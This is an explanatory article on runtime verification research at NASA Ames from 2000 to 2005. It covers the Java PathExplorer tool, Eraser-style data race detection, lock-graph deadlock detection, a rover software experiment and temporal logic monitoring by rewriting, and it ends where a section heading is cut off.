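# Runtime verification at NASA Ames, 2000–2005: Java PathExplorer, Eagle and trace analysis

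## Checking a program by watching it run: the idea, the group and the first tool

Runtime verification checks a program by analysing its actual executions with rigorous methods. Extra code in the program, called instrumentation, reports selected steps as they happen, such as a thread (one of several strands of execution inside the same program) taking a lock or writing a variable. Each report is an event, and the finite sequence of events is the execution trace. A separate program, the monitor, reads the trace and reports violations.

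Between about 2000 and 2005, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center in California built several tools of this kind. The first was Java PathExplorer, or JPaX, written by Klaus Havelund and Grigore Rosu, who also started the workshop around which the field organised itself. *Runtime verification past experiences and future projections* (Havelund, Reger and Rosu, 2019) defines the discipline broadly enough to include drawing pictures of traces and protecting a running system against its own errors. JPaX was narrower in scope. It checked a run against requirements the user had written, and it searched a run for signs of concurrency errors without the user having to write anything.

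### Between testing and model checking

Havelund and Rosu (2002), in *An Overview of the Runtime Verification Tool Java PathExplorer*, described ordinary testing as producing test cases by hand and then judging the results by hand. Judging by hand is slow, which makes it hard to run a large collection of tests overnight. In runtime verification, somebody writes the requirement once in a formal language, and a monitor checks every run against it.

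Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, compare the monitor to a test oracle, the part of a test that decides whether the output is right. They find that the two differ mostly in emphasis. Testers usually write an oracle directly, whereas people in runtime verification typically generate a monitor automatically from a high-level specification. They also seldom work on choosing inputs that would exercise the whole program.

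Picking runs is hardest when a program has several threads. The scheduler decides which thread runs next, so the same input can produce a different order of steps each time. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and with a third thread of the same length the number is about 5.6 trillion. An error may show up in only a few of these orders. Model checking deals with this by exploring all possible executions of a program or model, as far as time and memory allow. A model checker usually stores the states it has visited so that it doesn't explore them again. This saves a lot of work, but the number of states still tends to explode as threads and variables are added.

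Leucker and Schallhart also state precisely how much harder model checking is than monitoring. A requirement defines a set of acceptable traces. A monitor checks whether one given trace belongs to that set, while a model checker checks whether every trace of the system does. If the set is described by a nondeterministic finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states that may have several possible next moves), the monitor's problem is NLOGSPACE-complete, which means that memory proportional to the logarithm of the input is enough. The model checker's problem is PSPACE-complete, and most theorists believe that such problems have no fast general algorithm. A monitor can also work without a model of the program, even on library code that comes without its source.

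The drawback is limited coverage. If a trace violates a requirement, the program did violate it, but a clean trace shows only that this one run was clean. The Ames group tried to recover some coverage with algorithms that search one run for signs of errors that might occur in other runs. Havelund acknowledged in *Using Runtime Analysis to Guide Model Checking of Java Programs* that these algorithms may miss errors, because they work on an arbitrary run, and may produce false positives, which are warnings about errors that cannot happen. Their advantage was that examining one run scales very well.

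### From a model checker to a monitor

The Ames work grew out of a model checker, Java PathFinder, which had two generations. The first translated Java into Promela, the input language of the model checker Spin. Visser, Havelund and colleagues described two serious drawbacks of this approach in *Model Checking Programs*. Promela had no counterpart for some Java features, such as floating-point numbers, and the translator needed source code, which Java users often lack for libraries.

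The second generation therefore ran bytecode, the instructions that a Java compiler produces, on its own virtual machine. It could handle the whole language, but Spin was at least ten times faster. After much work on compressing stored states, PathFinder could evaluate between 6,000 and 10,000 states a second. Visser and colleagues believed that with further extensions and better hardware it could analyse systems of up to 10,000 lines.

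The group met a limit of model checking, and found a way around it, while studying a software failure on a NASA probe. Remote Agent, which controlled Deep Space 1 during an experiment in 1999, deadlocked in flight because its threads were waiting for one another and none could continue. Ames researchers translated the faulty code from Lisp into Java. According to the slides *JAVA Model Checking*, the Java version had 10<sup>60</sup> states, far too many for a tool that checked 10,000 a second. So the researchers first had PathFinder analyse a run of the program, which revealed a variable that threads accessed without protection. Using that finding and a simplified version of the program's data, the model checker found the deadlock within 15 seconds.

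In this arrangement, the analysis of a run still served to help the model checker. Two presentations at SPIN 2000, a model checking workshop at Stanford that Havelund helped to organise, encouraged the group to use it on its own. Havelund and Rosu later remembered them as invited talks, but the call for participation, Havelund (2000), in *SPIN 2000*, lists both as invited tool tutorials.

Jerry Harrow of Compaq presented Visual Threads, a tool that could warn of deadlocks and data races after a run in which neither had occurred. In a data race, two threads can access the same variable at once and at least one of them is writing to it. Doron Drusinsky presented Temporal Rover, a commercial tool that checked runs against temporal logic, a language for requirements about the order of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In his own paper for the workshop, Havelund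 had already described adding a race detector and a new deadlock detector to PathFinder, and had cited Visual Threads, so the tutorials probably strengthened an existing interest.

Rosu arrived at Ames the same year, in his first job after his doctorate, at the Research Institute for Advanced Computer Science. Havelund worked at Ames for contractors, including Kestrel Technology. He had spent years on specification languages and theorem proving, and wanted something more automatic. Rosu had trained in algebraic specification, and saw that techniques impractical for whole programs could be practical on a single trace. They decided not to work on generating test cases because many people were already studying that.

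Three others joined the work on Eagle, a later language in which users define their own monitoring logics. Howard Barringer was a professor at the University of Manchester, and Allen Goldberg worked for Kestrel Technology at Ames. Koushik Sen was a doctoral student at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, where Rosu had moved by late 2002.

Runtime verification also began at the University of Pennsylvania, where the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) project started in 1997 and published its first design in 1998, before JPaX existed. Kannan, Kim and colleagues, in *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*, describe it as an attempt to give runtime monitoring the formal framework it lacked. JPaX later borrowed from MaC.

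### Getting a trace with JPaX

A program has to produce a trace before a monitor can check it. Havelund and Rosu (2001), in *Monitoring Java Programs with Java PathExplorer*, automated this step with JTrek, a Compaq tool for reading and changing bytecode. JPaX walks through the compiled class files as syntax trees and inserts instructions at the places of interest, so the user does not have to edit the source. Temporal Rover users had to write their formulas into the source by hand, as comments that the tool turned into code.

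When the changed program runs, the inserted instructions emit six kinds of events, and different analyses need different kinds. In Java any object can serve as a lock, so the lock events name an object.

| Event | Meaning | Analyses that need it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| write(t, x) | thread t writes variable x | data races, temporal logic |
| read(t, x) | thread t reads variable x | data races |
| lock(t, o) | thread t locks object o | data races, deadlocks |
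| unlock(t, o) | thread t unlocks object o | data races, deadlocks |
| start(t1, t2) | thread t1 starts thread t2 | data races, deadlocks |
| join(t1, t2) | thread t1 waits for thread t2 to end | data races, deadlocks |

An instrumentation script selects the events. For concurrency errors, the user only has to say which analysis to run. Data race analysis is the most demanding because it needs every read and write of the variables that threads might share. Temporal logic needs only the writes to variables that affect the requirement. For temporal logic, the script also names conditions on the program's variables, and the requirement may refer only to those names. If a program keeps a temperature in a variable `temp`, for example, the script could define `hot` as `temp > 100`, and the requirement would use `hot` instead of `temp`. Havelund and Rosu took this separation from MaC. It lets engineers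 write the requirements before the program exists.

The program outputs its events as plain text, either to a file or through a socket, a connection between two running programs. An observer module receives the events and passes them to "observer rules", each of which performs one analysis. One rule might look for deadlocks while another sends the events to Maude, a general rewriting system that JPaX used as its engine for temporal logic. A user can add a rule without affecting the existing ones. Havelund and Rosu considered this an advance on Visual Threads, whose analyses were fixed inside the tool.

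The file and the socket correspond to what Leucker and Schallhart call offline and online monitoring. An offline monitor reads the recorded trace after the run ends. It can go through the trace several times, or even backwards, but it cannot report an error while the program is still running. An online monitor works during the run, possibly on another computer, so a warning can arrive in time for someone to act on it. It has to process events one by one and keep up with them, and it may not be able to store the whole trace.

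Both ways slow the program down, because the inserted instructions run inside it. In another early paper on the tool, Havelund and Rosu reported that passing events through JPaX's two buffers, from program to observer and from observer to Maude, sometimes slowed the program by a factor of ten. They suspected the link to Maude most, and took this as a reason to generate monitors that run directly in Java. A slowdown of that size is tolerable in a test laboratory, but it would be a serious obstacle to the other use they had in mind, monitoring safety-critical systems in operation. In a program with threads, the change in timing may also change which interleavings occur.

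Events such as lock(t, o) are not specific to Java, so the observer can analyse a trace whatever language the program was written in. Havelund and Rosu kept this general part separate under the name PathExplorer, which needs only a new instrumentation module to monitor C++. They tried this with Rich Washington of the Ames robotics group on the C++ code of a rover controller. With only the deadlock rule switched on, they found a potential deadlock that testing had missed. The 2001 papers give the size of the code as 90,000 lines and the 2002 overview as 35,000. Both figures are well above the 10,000 lines that Visser and colleagues hoped to reach with PathFinder, but the comparison slightly favours JPaX because it examined only one run of the code, while a model checker would have tried to examine them all.

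### The workshop and what became of it

Havelund and Rosu presented JPaX at the first Workshop on Runtime Verification (RV'01), which they organised. It was a satellite workshop of CAV 2001, a conference on computer-aided verification, and took place in Paris on 23 July 2001, the day after the main conference. The dblp bibliography lists eleven papers under *1st RV@CAV 2001*, with JPaX followed directly by Java-MaC, the Pennsylvania group's tool for Java. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues date the field's beginning as a community under that name to this workshop.

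The meeting has happened every year since. Barringer, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *Application for a B-ranking of RV*, record that the proceedings appeared in Electronic Notes in Theoretical Computer Science until 2005 and in Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science from 2006. The workshop became a conference in 2010. Its steering committee has excluded test-input generation to keep it from becoming "yet another testing conference", just as Havelund and Rosu excluded it from their own project in 2000. In 2018 their JPaX paper from the first workshop received the conference's Test of Time award.

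The 25th International Conference on Runtime Verification met in Graz, Austria, in September 2025. It drew 64 submissions, and the proceedings contain 22 regular papers, according to the publisher's description of *Runtime Verification* at Schweitzer Online. Havelund was still contributing, with a paper on specification languages for monitoring. The 26th conference was set for Kingston, Canada, from 6 to 9 October 2026. The conference's *Call for Papers* (2026) kept instrumentation, specification languages and concurrent systems on its list of topics, and also invited work on systems with learned components and on agents built from large language models. The programme, *Runtime Verification 2026*, also covered older topics, including a tool that makes concurrency bugs in Go programs reproducible.

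## Finding deadlocks and data races from a single run

A data race is hard to observe directly because two threads have to access the same variable at the same moment. JPaX instead checks a stricter condition, that for every shared variable there is at least one lock that every thread holds whenever it accesses the variable. Only one thread can hold a lock at a time, so a program that follows this rule has no data races. A program that breaks the rule will usually break it in any run that executes the faulty code, whatever order the threads run in. Havelund and Rosu argued that this kind of analysis is much more likely to find an existing race or deadlock than a run is to trigger it.

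The rule produces false positives because a program can break it and still be safe, for example if one thread fills in a table without a lock before any other thread can see it. The rule also misses errors in code that no thread executed during the recorded run, and because it covers only locks, it misses other kinds of threading errors.

### The Eraser algorithm

JPaX took its race analysis from Eraser, a tool for Digital Unix that Savage, Burrows and colleagues presented in *Eraser* (1997). Earlier race detectors relied on the "happens-before" relation, which orders events in the same thread by when they occurred, and events in different threads if synchronisation forced one to come before the other. Two accesses to a variable form a potential race if neither happens before the other and at least one is a write.

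The weakness of this approach is that the result depends heavily on the scheduler. Suppose one thread writes `y` and then takes and releases a lock, while another thread takes and releases the same lock and then writes `y`. If the first thread runs first, the lock orders the two writes and the detector reports nothing. In another run, the writes could happen at the same time. Eraser warns in both cases because no lock protects `y`.

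For each thread *t*, Eraser keeps the set held(*t*) of locks that the thread currently holds. For each variable *x*, it keeps a set C(*x*) of candidate locks, meaning those that every thread so far has held when accessing *x*. At each access by a thread *t* it performs one calculation:

C(*x*) := C(*x*) ∩ held(*t*)

If C(*x*) becomes empty, no single lock protects *x* and Eraser issues a warning. For instance, if one thread accesses *x* while holding only lock L1, C(*x*) shrinks to {L1}. If another thread then accesses *x* while holding only L2, C(*x*) becomes empty. The original algorithm starts C(*x*) as the set of all locks in the program. A Java program creates its locks as it runs, so Havelund instead started with the locks that the accessing thread holds.

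This simple version gives too many warnings. Programmers often initialise a variable without a lock, which is safe while no other thread can reach it. Several threads can also safely read a variable without a lock once no thread changes it any more. Eraser therefore gives each variable a state as well as a lock set.

| State | When the variable enters it | What Eraser does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virgin | the program allocates the variable | nothing |
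| Exclusive | one thread starts using it | leaves the lock set alone |
| Shared | another thread reads it | shrinks the lock set but doesn't warn |
| Shared-Modified | another thread writes to it, or any thread writes to it while it is Shared | shrinks the lock set and warns if it is empty |

The extra states reduce false positives but can make Eraser miss races it would otherwise catch. For example, a thread might make a variable available to others before it has finished initialising it. Eraser catches this only if another thread accesses the variable before the last initialising step. Savage and colleagues didn't think this had been a problem, but acknowledged that they couldn't be sure.

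Tests of Eraser support the claim that the schedule matters little. The researchers reran two large server programs with two threads instead of ten and got the same race reports. They also put two old races back into the indexing engine of AltaVista, a web search service. The engine's programmer had taken months to find these races. Using Eraser, one of the researchers found both within minutes without knowing where they were.

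False positives were a bigger problem. Eraser reported more than a hundred races in AltaVista's indexing engine, its test program and its web server, and most were false alarms. The main cause was memory that the program reused for a new purpose without signaling the change to Eraser. The researchers eliminated the false alarms by adding 24 annotations to the source code. Programs also typically ran 10 to 30 times slower under Eraser because it had to check every access to shared memory.

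### A repair that creates a deadlock

Havelund and Rosu illustrated both of JPaX's analyses with one small program. Each object of the class `Value` holds an integer `x`, and its `add` method adds another `Value` object's `x` to its own. The method is `synchronized`, so a thread that calls it holds the object's lock until the method returns. It reads the other object's `x` by calling that object's `get` method, which takes no lock. The program creates two objects, `v1` and `v2`, and starts two threads. Thread A runs `v1.add(v2)` and thread B runs `v2.add(v1)`.

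Eraser finds the race whether A or B runs first. The main thread initialises v1's `x`, which makes the variable Exclusive. If A runs next, it reads and writes `x` while holding v1's lock, so the variable becomes Shared-Modified with the lock set {v1}. B then reads `x` while holding only v2's lock, which empties the set, and JPaX warns. If B reads first, the set starts as {v2}. A's read empties it, and A's write then triggers the warning. JPaX reports the same problem for v2, with the threads' roles reversed.

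Making `get` synchronized too removes the race but allows a deadlock. Every thread that accesses v1's number after initialisation now holds v1's lock. But A takes v1's lock and then needs v2's, while B takes v2's and then needs v1's. If each thread gets its first lock before either gets its second, both wait forever.

JPaX looks for such deadlocks with a graph whose nodes are the locks that threads take. When a thread that already holds lock L1 takes lock L2, JPaX draws an arrow from L1 to L2. A cycle in the graph means that threads may be able to block one another, so JPaX gives a warning. JPaX can find the problem in any complete run of the repaired program, because the program always produces an arrow from v1 to v2 and another from v2 to v1, even if A finishes before B starts.

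The deadlock disappears if both threads have to take a third lock, called a gate lock, before they call `add`. Only one of them can then be inside at a time. The cycle between v1 and v2 is still in the graph, though, so the basic algorithm, which Compaq's Visual Threads also used, would still give a warning. JPaX filters out three kinds of false cycle:

- In a single-threaded cycle, one thread takes the locks in both orders at different times. It can't deadlock with itself.
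- In a guarded cycle, all the threads involved hold a common gate lock, as in the example.
- In a thread-segmented cycle, the conflicting pieces of code can never run at the same time. A main thread might take lock A and then B, release both, and only then start another thread that takes B and then A. JPaX recognises this from the start and join events in the trace.

*Dynamic Deadlock Analysis of Multi-threaded Programs* (2005) describes the extended algorithm, which Havelund developed with Saddek Bensalem. GoodLock, Havelund's earlier deadlock detector for PathFinder, already allowed for gate locks, but it compared threads two at a time, so it missed deadlocks in which three threads each hold a lock that the next one needs. The lock graph can show cycles of any length.

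A test of GoodLock showed how well this kind of analysis scales. Havelund ran the faulty `Value` program together with 40 unrelated threads, which gave it more than 10<sup>160</sup> states. After 25 seconds no new locking patterns were appearing, and GoodLock identified the two threads at fault. PathFinder then explored only those two and the main thread, and found the deadlock in 1.6 seconds.

Lock graphs can't reveal every deadlock. A Java thread can also wait for a signal from another thread, and if it starts waiting just after the signal is sent, it may wait forever, even though there is no cycle of locks. This happened in Remote Agent. The planner checked that no new event had arrived, but the executive sent a signal before the planner began to wait, so the planner missed it. Eraser's warning about an unprotected event counter was the clue that led PathFinder to the error.

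### Races that involve several variables

A program can protect every variable with a lock and still leave its data inconsistent. In *High-Level Data Races*, Artho, Havelund and Biere give the example of a point whose coordinates, `x` and `y`, are protected by the same lock. One thread sets `x` to zero, releases the lock, then acquires it again to set `y` to zero. Between these steps, another thread may read the new `x` with the old `y`. Eraser reports no race because every access was made while holding the lock.

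Eraser records which locks go with each variable, whereas Artho and colleagues recorded which variables go with each lock. They call the set of variables a thread accesses during one locked block a "view". If a thread accesses both coordinates of a point, `x` and `y`, in one block, its view is {`x`, `y`}. A second thread that only uses `x` has the view {`x`}, which is harmless. A third thread that uses `x` in one block and `y` in another has the views {`x`} and {`y`}, which triggers a warning.

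The general rule uses one thread's largest views, meaning those that no other view of the same thread contains. For each of them, the non-empty intersections with another thread's views must form a chain, so that of any two, one contains the other. The sets {x} and {y} don't form a chain because neither contains the other.

The method has to infer from the program's behaviour which variables belong together, and the inference can be wrong. If every thread handles `x` and `y` separately, no view contains both and the method misses the problem. When Artho and colleagues added the analysis to JPaX and tried it on four programs, it gave three warnings and found no confirmed errors. Two were false alarms about an elevator simulator. The third concerned six variables in a Java model of the K9 rover's controller, where the developer explained that the broad locking was a deliberate optimisation.

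The slowdown caused by this early, unoptimised version also varied greatly. The elevator simulator slowed from 16.7 to 17.5 seconds, but a numerical program slowed from 0.8 to 343 seconds. Some other programs produced logs of more than half a gigabyte, too large to analyse.

### Prediction since Eraser

Later race detectors have tried to avoid Eraser's false positives by examining the order of events as well as the locks. They look for another order of the recorded events that the program could have produced, and in which two threads access the same variable at the same time. Some can guarantee that a warning corresponds to a real error, which Eraser could not, but they need more computation. They still depend on what the program did in the recorded run.

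Deadlock detection has developed in a similar direction. Agarwal, Bensalem and colleagues kept the lock graph as the basis for further techniques in *Detection of Deadlock Potentials in Multi-Threaded Programs*. More recently, *Partial Orders for Precise and Efficient Dynamic Deadlock Prediction* (van den Heuvel, Sulzmann and Thiemann, 2025) used information about which events must come before others. JPaX's thread-segment filter had already used a little of this information.

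Lock sets remain common in deadlock analysis, according to *Beyond Per-Thread Lock Sets* (Sulzmann, 2025). The usual version considers only the locks a thread took itself, which causes both false positives and missed deadlocks. For example, a thread may hold a gate lock while it starts another thread and waits for that thread to finish. The gate lock then also protects the new thread's work, but the new thread's lock set doesn't include it.

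### The experiment on the rover executive

The best evidence on how JPaX performed in practice comes from a controlled experiment at Ames. In *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues compared ordinary testing with runtime analysis, model checking and static analysis, which examines code without running it. Four teams, one for each method, worked on the rover executive, the program that carries out plans on K9, an experimental Ames rover.

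Operators had previously controlled planetary rovers with long sequences of detailed commands. A plan is more flexible because it consists of tasks with conditions attached. In one sample plan, the first drive must end within 20 seconds. The second must start within 10 seconds of the end of the first and finish between 1 and 30 seconds after it starts. The plan is set so that the executive goes ahead with the second drive even if the first fails. Separate threads interpret the plan, keep time, send commands to the rover and watch for changes in its state, which creates many opportunities for concurrency errors.

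The executive's core functions took up about 9,600 of its 35,000 lines of C++. The tools couldn't analyse C++, so the organisers translated the core into 7,300 lines of Java and 4,500 lines of C, simplifying some parts and leaving out others. The results therefore apply to a reduced version of the program.

The organisers then took 12 old bugs from the developers' version-control logs and put them back into the code. Five were deadlocks, two were data races and five were plan bugs, which make the executive carry out a plan incorrectly. One deadlock was used as a training example and one race turned out to be in code that could never run, which left ten. The organisers recognised that bugs the developers had already found were likely to be the easiest for traditional methods to find, which should have helped the testing team.

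Four Ames computer scientists and four doctoral students on summer internships worked in teams of two. The organisers assigned people to the methods they knew best and gave everyone three days of training. The teams then received three successive versions of the code, each with seven of the known bugs, and had 16 hours for each version. They reported every hour how they had spent their time. They sent all questions to the organisers through a mailing list to avoid accidental hints.

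The static analysis team used PolySpace Verifier, a commercial tool, on the C version and looked for different kinds of errors, so the organisers left it out of the comparison. The other three teams had the same Java code. Brat and colleagues described the results for most of the concurrency bugs individually:

| Seeded bug | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
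| Deadlock 3, very simple | found early | found early | found early |
| Deadlock 1, more subtle, only in version 2 | missed | found early | found early |
| Deadlock 2, the most complex, only in version 3 | missed | missed | found |
| Data race, in all three versions | missed | found in every version | found only in version 3 |

JPaX found all the seeded deadlocks that involved a cycle of locks. Deadlock 2 involved waiting for a signal, a kind of deadlock JPaX wasn't designed to detect. The team usually ran JPaX on a few simple plans as soon as a new version arrived, and found most of the concurrency bugs that way within the first day. Near the end they wrote plans meant to exercise as many locking instructions as possible, but found no new concurrency errors with them.

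JPaX also gave no false positives, which Brat and colleagues found particularly interesting because the method can produce them. The participants judged the warnings by reading the code, without trying to trigger the errors, but several warnings matched bugs that the organisers had planted. The code had only one reachable race, so the experiment is weaker evidence about race detection than about deadlock detection.

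The model checking team found almost all the known bugs, but had to work harder to find them. It kept PathFinder running nearly all the time in versions 2 and 3, and spent hours on a false error report caused by the model's simplified treatment of time. Mistakes in the organisers' material also hindered the team. The program meant to generate every plan up to a given size left some out, which hid one plan bug until the last version.

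The runtime analysis team did best on plan bugs, and the testing team did worst. The testers had set out to write troublesome plans, but they missed two bugs that malformed plans would have triggered, because they didn't try the combinations systematically. The runtime analysis team's tools contributed little to its success, however. The team found many of the plan bugs much as the testers did, by printing what the executive did and comparing this with what the plan required. One member also came to know the code almost as well as its developer and found bugs by reading it.

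The teams also reported 18 bugs that the organisers hadn't known about, three of them deadlocks and the rest plan bugs. The testers found two of the deadlocks by changing thread priorities and adding pauses, so ordinary testing could find some concurrency errors. Testing and runtime analysis found many of the new bugs, with little overlap, while model checking found only two. The organisers couldn't always tell whether two reports described the same bug, and left all 18 out of their comparison, which probably made testing look less effective than it was.

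Each team had two people, so differences in skill could easily have outweighed differences between the methods, and Brat and colleagues said they couldn't draw statistically valid conclusions. The organisers also had a stake in the outcome, since they included Havelund and Willem Visser, one of PathFinder's developers. Their advice to use runtime analysis among the first techniques on new code still seems reasonable, because JPaX took almost no preparation and the errors it missed are no reason to avoid running it first.

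The runtime analysis team was less happy with DBRover, Drusinsky's tool for checking runs against temporal logic formulas with time limits. The organisers had asked the team to use it as much as possible. For each plan, the team had to write formulas, generate code from them and insert it into the executive by hand. They called writing formulas a "consistent overhead", and for simple plans they found it easier to read the printed output.

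Brat and colleagues replied that real plans would be much longer, and that formulas are worth writing when people run many tests repeatedly. DBRover did catch some errors that the team had missed in the output. The participants said they would have used DBRover more if a tool had written the formulas for them, and the organisers built one after the experiment.

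## Checking a run against temporal requirements

Deadlocks and data races are errors in any program, so JPaX can look for them without a specification. A rule such as "the traffic light never goes from green to red without showing yellow in between" applies to only one program, so users have to write it. They do this in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single sequences of states. In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs. Researchers had since used it mostly with theorem provers and model checkers, on scaled-down models of real systems.

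For the monitor, a state is a list of named conditions, such as `green` and `red`, each of them true or false. The instrumented program reports a condition whenever its value changes, and the monitor updates its list. Formulas combine the conditions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and with four operators about the future:

| Operator | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| □F, "always F" | F holds now and in every later state |
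| ◇F, "eventually F" | F holds now or in some later state |
| ○F, "next F" | F holds in the next state |
| F U G, "F until G" | G holds now or later, and F holds in every state before that |

This "until" is the strong version, which requires G to happen. Weak until also accepts a run in which G never happens, as long as F holds throughout. The traffic rule, which Havelund and Rosu used as their running example, becomes

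□(green → (¬red U yellow))

In words, whenever the light is green, it must not be red until it has been yellow.

### When the trace ends

LTL is normally defined over infinite traces. This suits an operating system, which ideally is always ready for another request. But a test run ends, and the monitor then has to give a verdict on formulas whose truth depends on later states.

Havelund and Rosu considered treating every condition as false after the last state, or every condition as true. They rejected both because the monitor could report a violation at the end even when a condition had held throughout the run. JPaX instead acts as if the last state repeated forever. In that state □F, ◇F and ○F all mean the same as F, and F U G means the same as G.

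JPaX treats a finite trace as if its last state repeated forever, which makes some formulas true on every finite trace even though they are not always true in standard LTL. For example, ◇(□a ∨ □¬a) means that `a` eventually stays true or stays false. An infinite trace in which `a` keeps alternating violates this formula, but every finite trace satisfies it because `a` keeps the value it has in the last state. The formula □◇a normally means that `a` happens infinitely often, but on a finite trace it is true exactly when `a` holds in the last state. Havelund and Rosu concluded that requirements of this kind make little sense on finite traces without statistics.

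The same difficulty affects a much more common requirement, `□(p → ◇q)`, or "every `p` is followed by a `q`". The monitor reports that the formula holds if every `p` in the run was followed by a `q`, and a violation if the last `p` was not, although a longer run might have reversed either verdict. A program that answers 999 requests and stops before answering the thousandth gets the same verdict as one that never answers any. Havelund and Rosu thought that users would need additional information, such as statistics on a formula's successes and failures along the trace.

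Verdicts are more useful for safety requirements, which forbid some bad event. Nothing later in the run can undo a violation, so a reported violation is definite.

Researchers have since proposed other definitions for finite traces. The *RuleRunner technical report* (2013) lists FLTL, RV-LTL, LTL3 and LTL±, among others. LTL3 adds the verdict "inconclusive" for traces that could still be extended to either satisfy or violate the requirement. This avoids premature verdicts, but it doesn't help with "every p is followed by a q", where the verdict is always inconclusive because any finite trace could be extended either way.

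### Rewriting the formula after each state

JPaX's simplest monitor for future-time LTL stores only a formula. After each state, it replaces the formula with one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. Havelund and Rosu (2001) presented this method in *Monitoring Programs using Rewriting*. It uses Maude to replace the formula. Maude applies a set of equations from left to right until none applies.

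If F is the current formula and s is the new state, F{s} stands for what must hold afterwards. For a simple condition, F{s} is just its value in s. Eight equations cover the four operators, with one equation per operator for ordinary states and one for the last state. These are the equations for "always" and "until":

| Operator | More states follow | s is the last state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| always | (□F){s} = □F ∧ F{s} | (□F){s} = F{s} |
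| until | (F U G){s} = G{s} ∨ (F{s} ∧ (F U G)) | (F U G){s} = G{s} |

"Always F" must still hold for the rest of the trace, along with whatever F requires after this state. "F until G" is satisfied if G holds. Otherwise, F must hold now and "F until G" must hold for the rest of the trace.

Let R be the traffic formula and W the part ¬red U yellow. Suppose the light shows green, then green again, then red.

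1. In the first state, `green` is true, so W must hold. Yellow has not come, but neither has red, so W carries over. The formula becomes R ∧ W.
2. In the second state, R again produces R ∧ W, and W again carries over. Maude removes the duplicate and R ∧ W remains.
3. In the third state, `yellow` is false and `red` is true, so W becomes false. This makes the whole formula false, and the monitor reports a violation.

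If the third state had been yellow, W would have become true and only R would have remained, as at the start.

The monitor would also report a violation if the run had stopped in the second state, even though the light had behaved correctly up to then. JPaX treats the light as staying green forever, so the yellow that strong until requires never comes. The run would pass with weak until, because red never comes either.

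Removing duplicates is essential because the formula would otherwise grow with every state. JPaX removes them with a known procedure that puts every formula into a standard form, in which repeated parts cancel out.

An obvious way to implement the definitions takes time exponential in the length of the trace, so it is useless for long runs. Checking a trace with the eight equations takes time proportional to its length, but in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the size of the formula. In *Program Monitoring with LTL in EAGLE*, Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues established upper bounds on the time and memory that Eagle needs to monitor LTL, and these bounds also grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

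Havelund and Rosu found the method fast enough in practice. Maude could perform up to 3 million rewriting steps a second on an 800 MHz processor, and storing results for reuse could make the monitor more than ten times faster. They also compared it with a 1,400-line Java program based on Giannakopoulou and Havelund's *Automata-Based Verification of Temporal Properties on Running Programs* (2001). That program turns a formula into a finite automaton by adapting a standard construction for infinite traces. Havelund and Rosu noticed no significant difference in speed, but they were timing JPaX as a whole, so delays elsewhere in the tool may have hidden one.

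Rewriting was attractive mainly because it needed little code. Future-time LTL, past-time LTL and their underlying propositional logic together took fewer than 130 lines of Maude, so an advanced user could reasonably define a new logic.

### Building a state machine in advance

In the traffic example, the monitor's formula was always R, R ∧ W or false. JPaX can find all such formulas before the program runs. It starts from the original formula, applies the equations for every combination of conditions, and repeats this with each new formula until no more appear. Each formula then becomes one state of a finite state machine. If two formulas look different but are equivalent on finite traces, JPaX merges them, so the machine has as few states as possible.

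The traffic formula produces a machine with two states, besides the final verdicts. State 1 corresponds to R and state 2 to R ∧ W:

| Machine state | More of the trace follows | The trace ends here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, nothing pending | if yellow, or if not green, stay in 1; otherwise, report a violation if red, or go to 2 if not | violation if green but not yellow; otherwise satisfied |
| 2, waiting for yellow | if yellow, go to 1; otherwise, report a violation if red, or stay in 2 if not | satisfied if yellow; otherwise violation |

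The machine allows for several lights being on at once because nothing in the formula rules this out.

It also evaluates each condition only if its value matters. In state 2, for instance, it never evaluates `green`. This can save a lot of time when a condition is slow to evaluate, such as whether an array is sorted. For a trace of n events and a formula with k different conditions, the running time is at most proportional to n × k.

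Building the machine is the computationally demanding step. Havelund and Rosu's program took about 0.2 seconds for the traffic formula. It took 1.3 seconds for a U (b U (c U d)), which needs three states, and 13.2 seconds for ((a U b) U c) U d, which differs only in its brackets but needs seven. In the worst case, the time and memory needed grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

Havelund and Rosu didn't expect this to matter much, since people rarely nest temporal operators so deeply and tend to make mistakes when they do. The formulas they wanted to check never took more than a few seconds. Still, they recommended the method only for fairly small formulas, where minimizing overhead during the run justifies the preparation.

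A state machine is also easy to insert into the program itself. In *Specification and Error Pattern Based Program Monitoring*, Havelund, Johnson and Rosu wrote the traffic formula as a comment in Java source code. Their tool expanded the comment into a `switch` statement that throws an exception when the light violates the formula. The program can catch the exception and try to recover, and the developer learns exactly where the violation occurred. However, this requires the source code, and the program has to wait while the monitor runs.

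### Looking at the past

Past-time LTL has operators that mirror those for the future: "previously", "eventually in the past", "always in the past" and "since". "F since G", written F S G, means that G held at some point and F has held in every state after that. Havelund and colleagues also wrote the traffic rule in this form:

red → (¬green S yellow)

If the light is red, it must not have been green since it was last yellow. The monitor checks this in every state and always gets either true or false. A run that stops on green now passes because the light never turned red. The two versions aren't quite equivalent. "Since" also has a strong and a weak form. The strong form used here rejects a run that begins on red, because there has been no yellow yet, while the weak form would accept it.

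Havelund and Rosu (2003) point out in *Efficient monitoring of safety properties* that past-time LTL can express the same properties as future-time LTL, but that its formulas can be exponentially shorter. For example, in past-time LTL, "every response must follow a request" becomes "if there is a response, there has been a request". The future-time version, ¬(¬request U (response ∧ ¬request)), is much harder to read.

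JPaX also borrowed some operators from MaC, the Pennsylvania group's framework. These express that a condition has just become true, that it has just become false, or that one condition has occurred and another has not occurred since. An engineer could use the last of these to require that a web server has rebooted and has not been down since. Havelund and Rosu proved in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* that these operators add no expressive power to the standard ones, but kept them because they make formulas shorter and more natural.

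### Two arrays of bits

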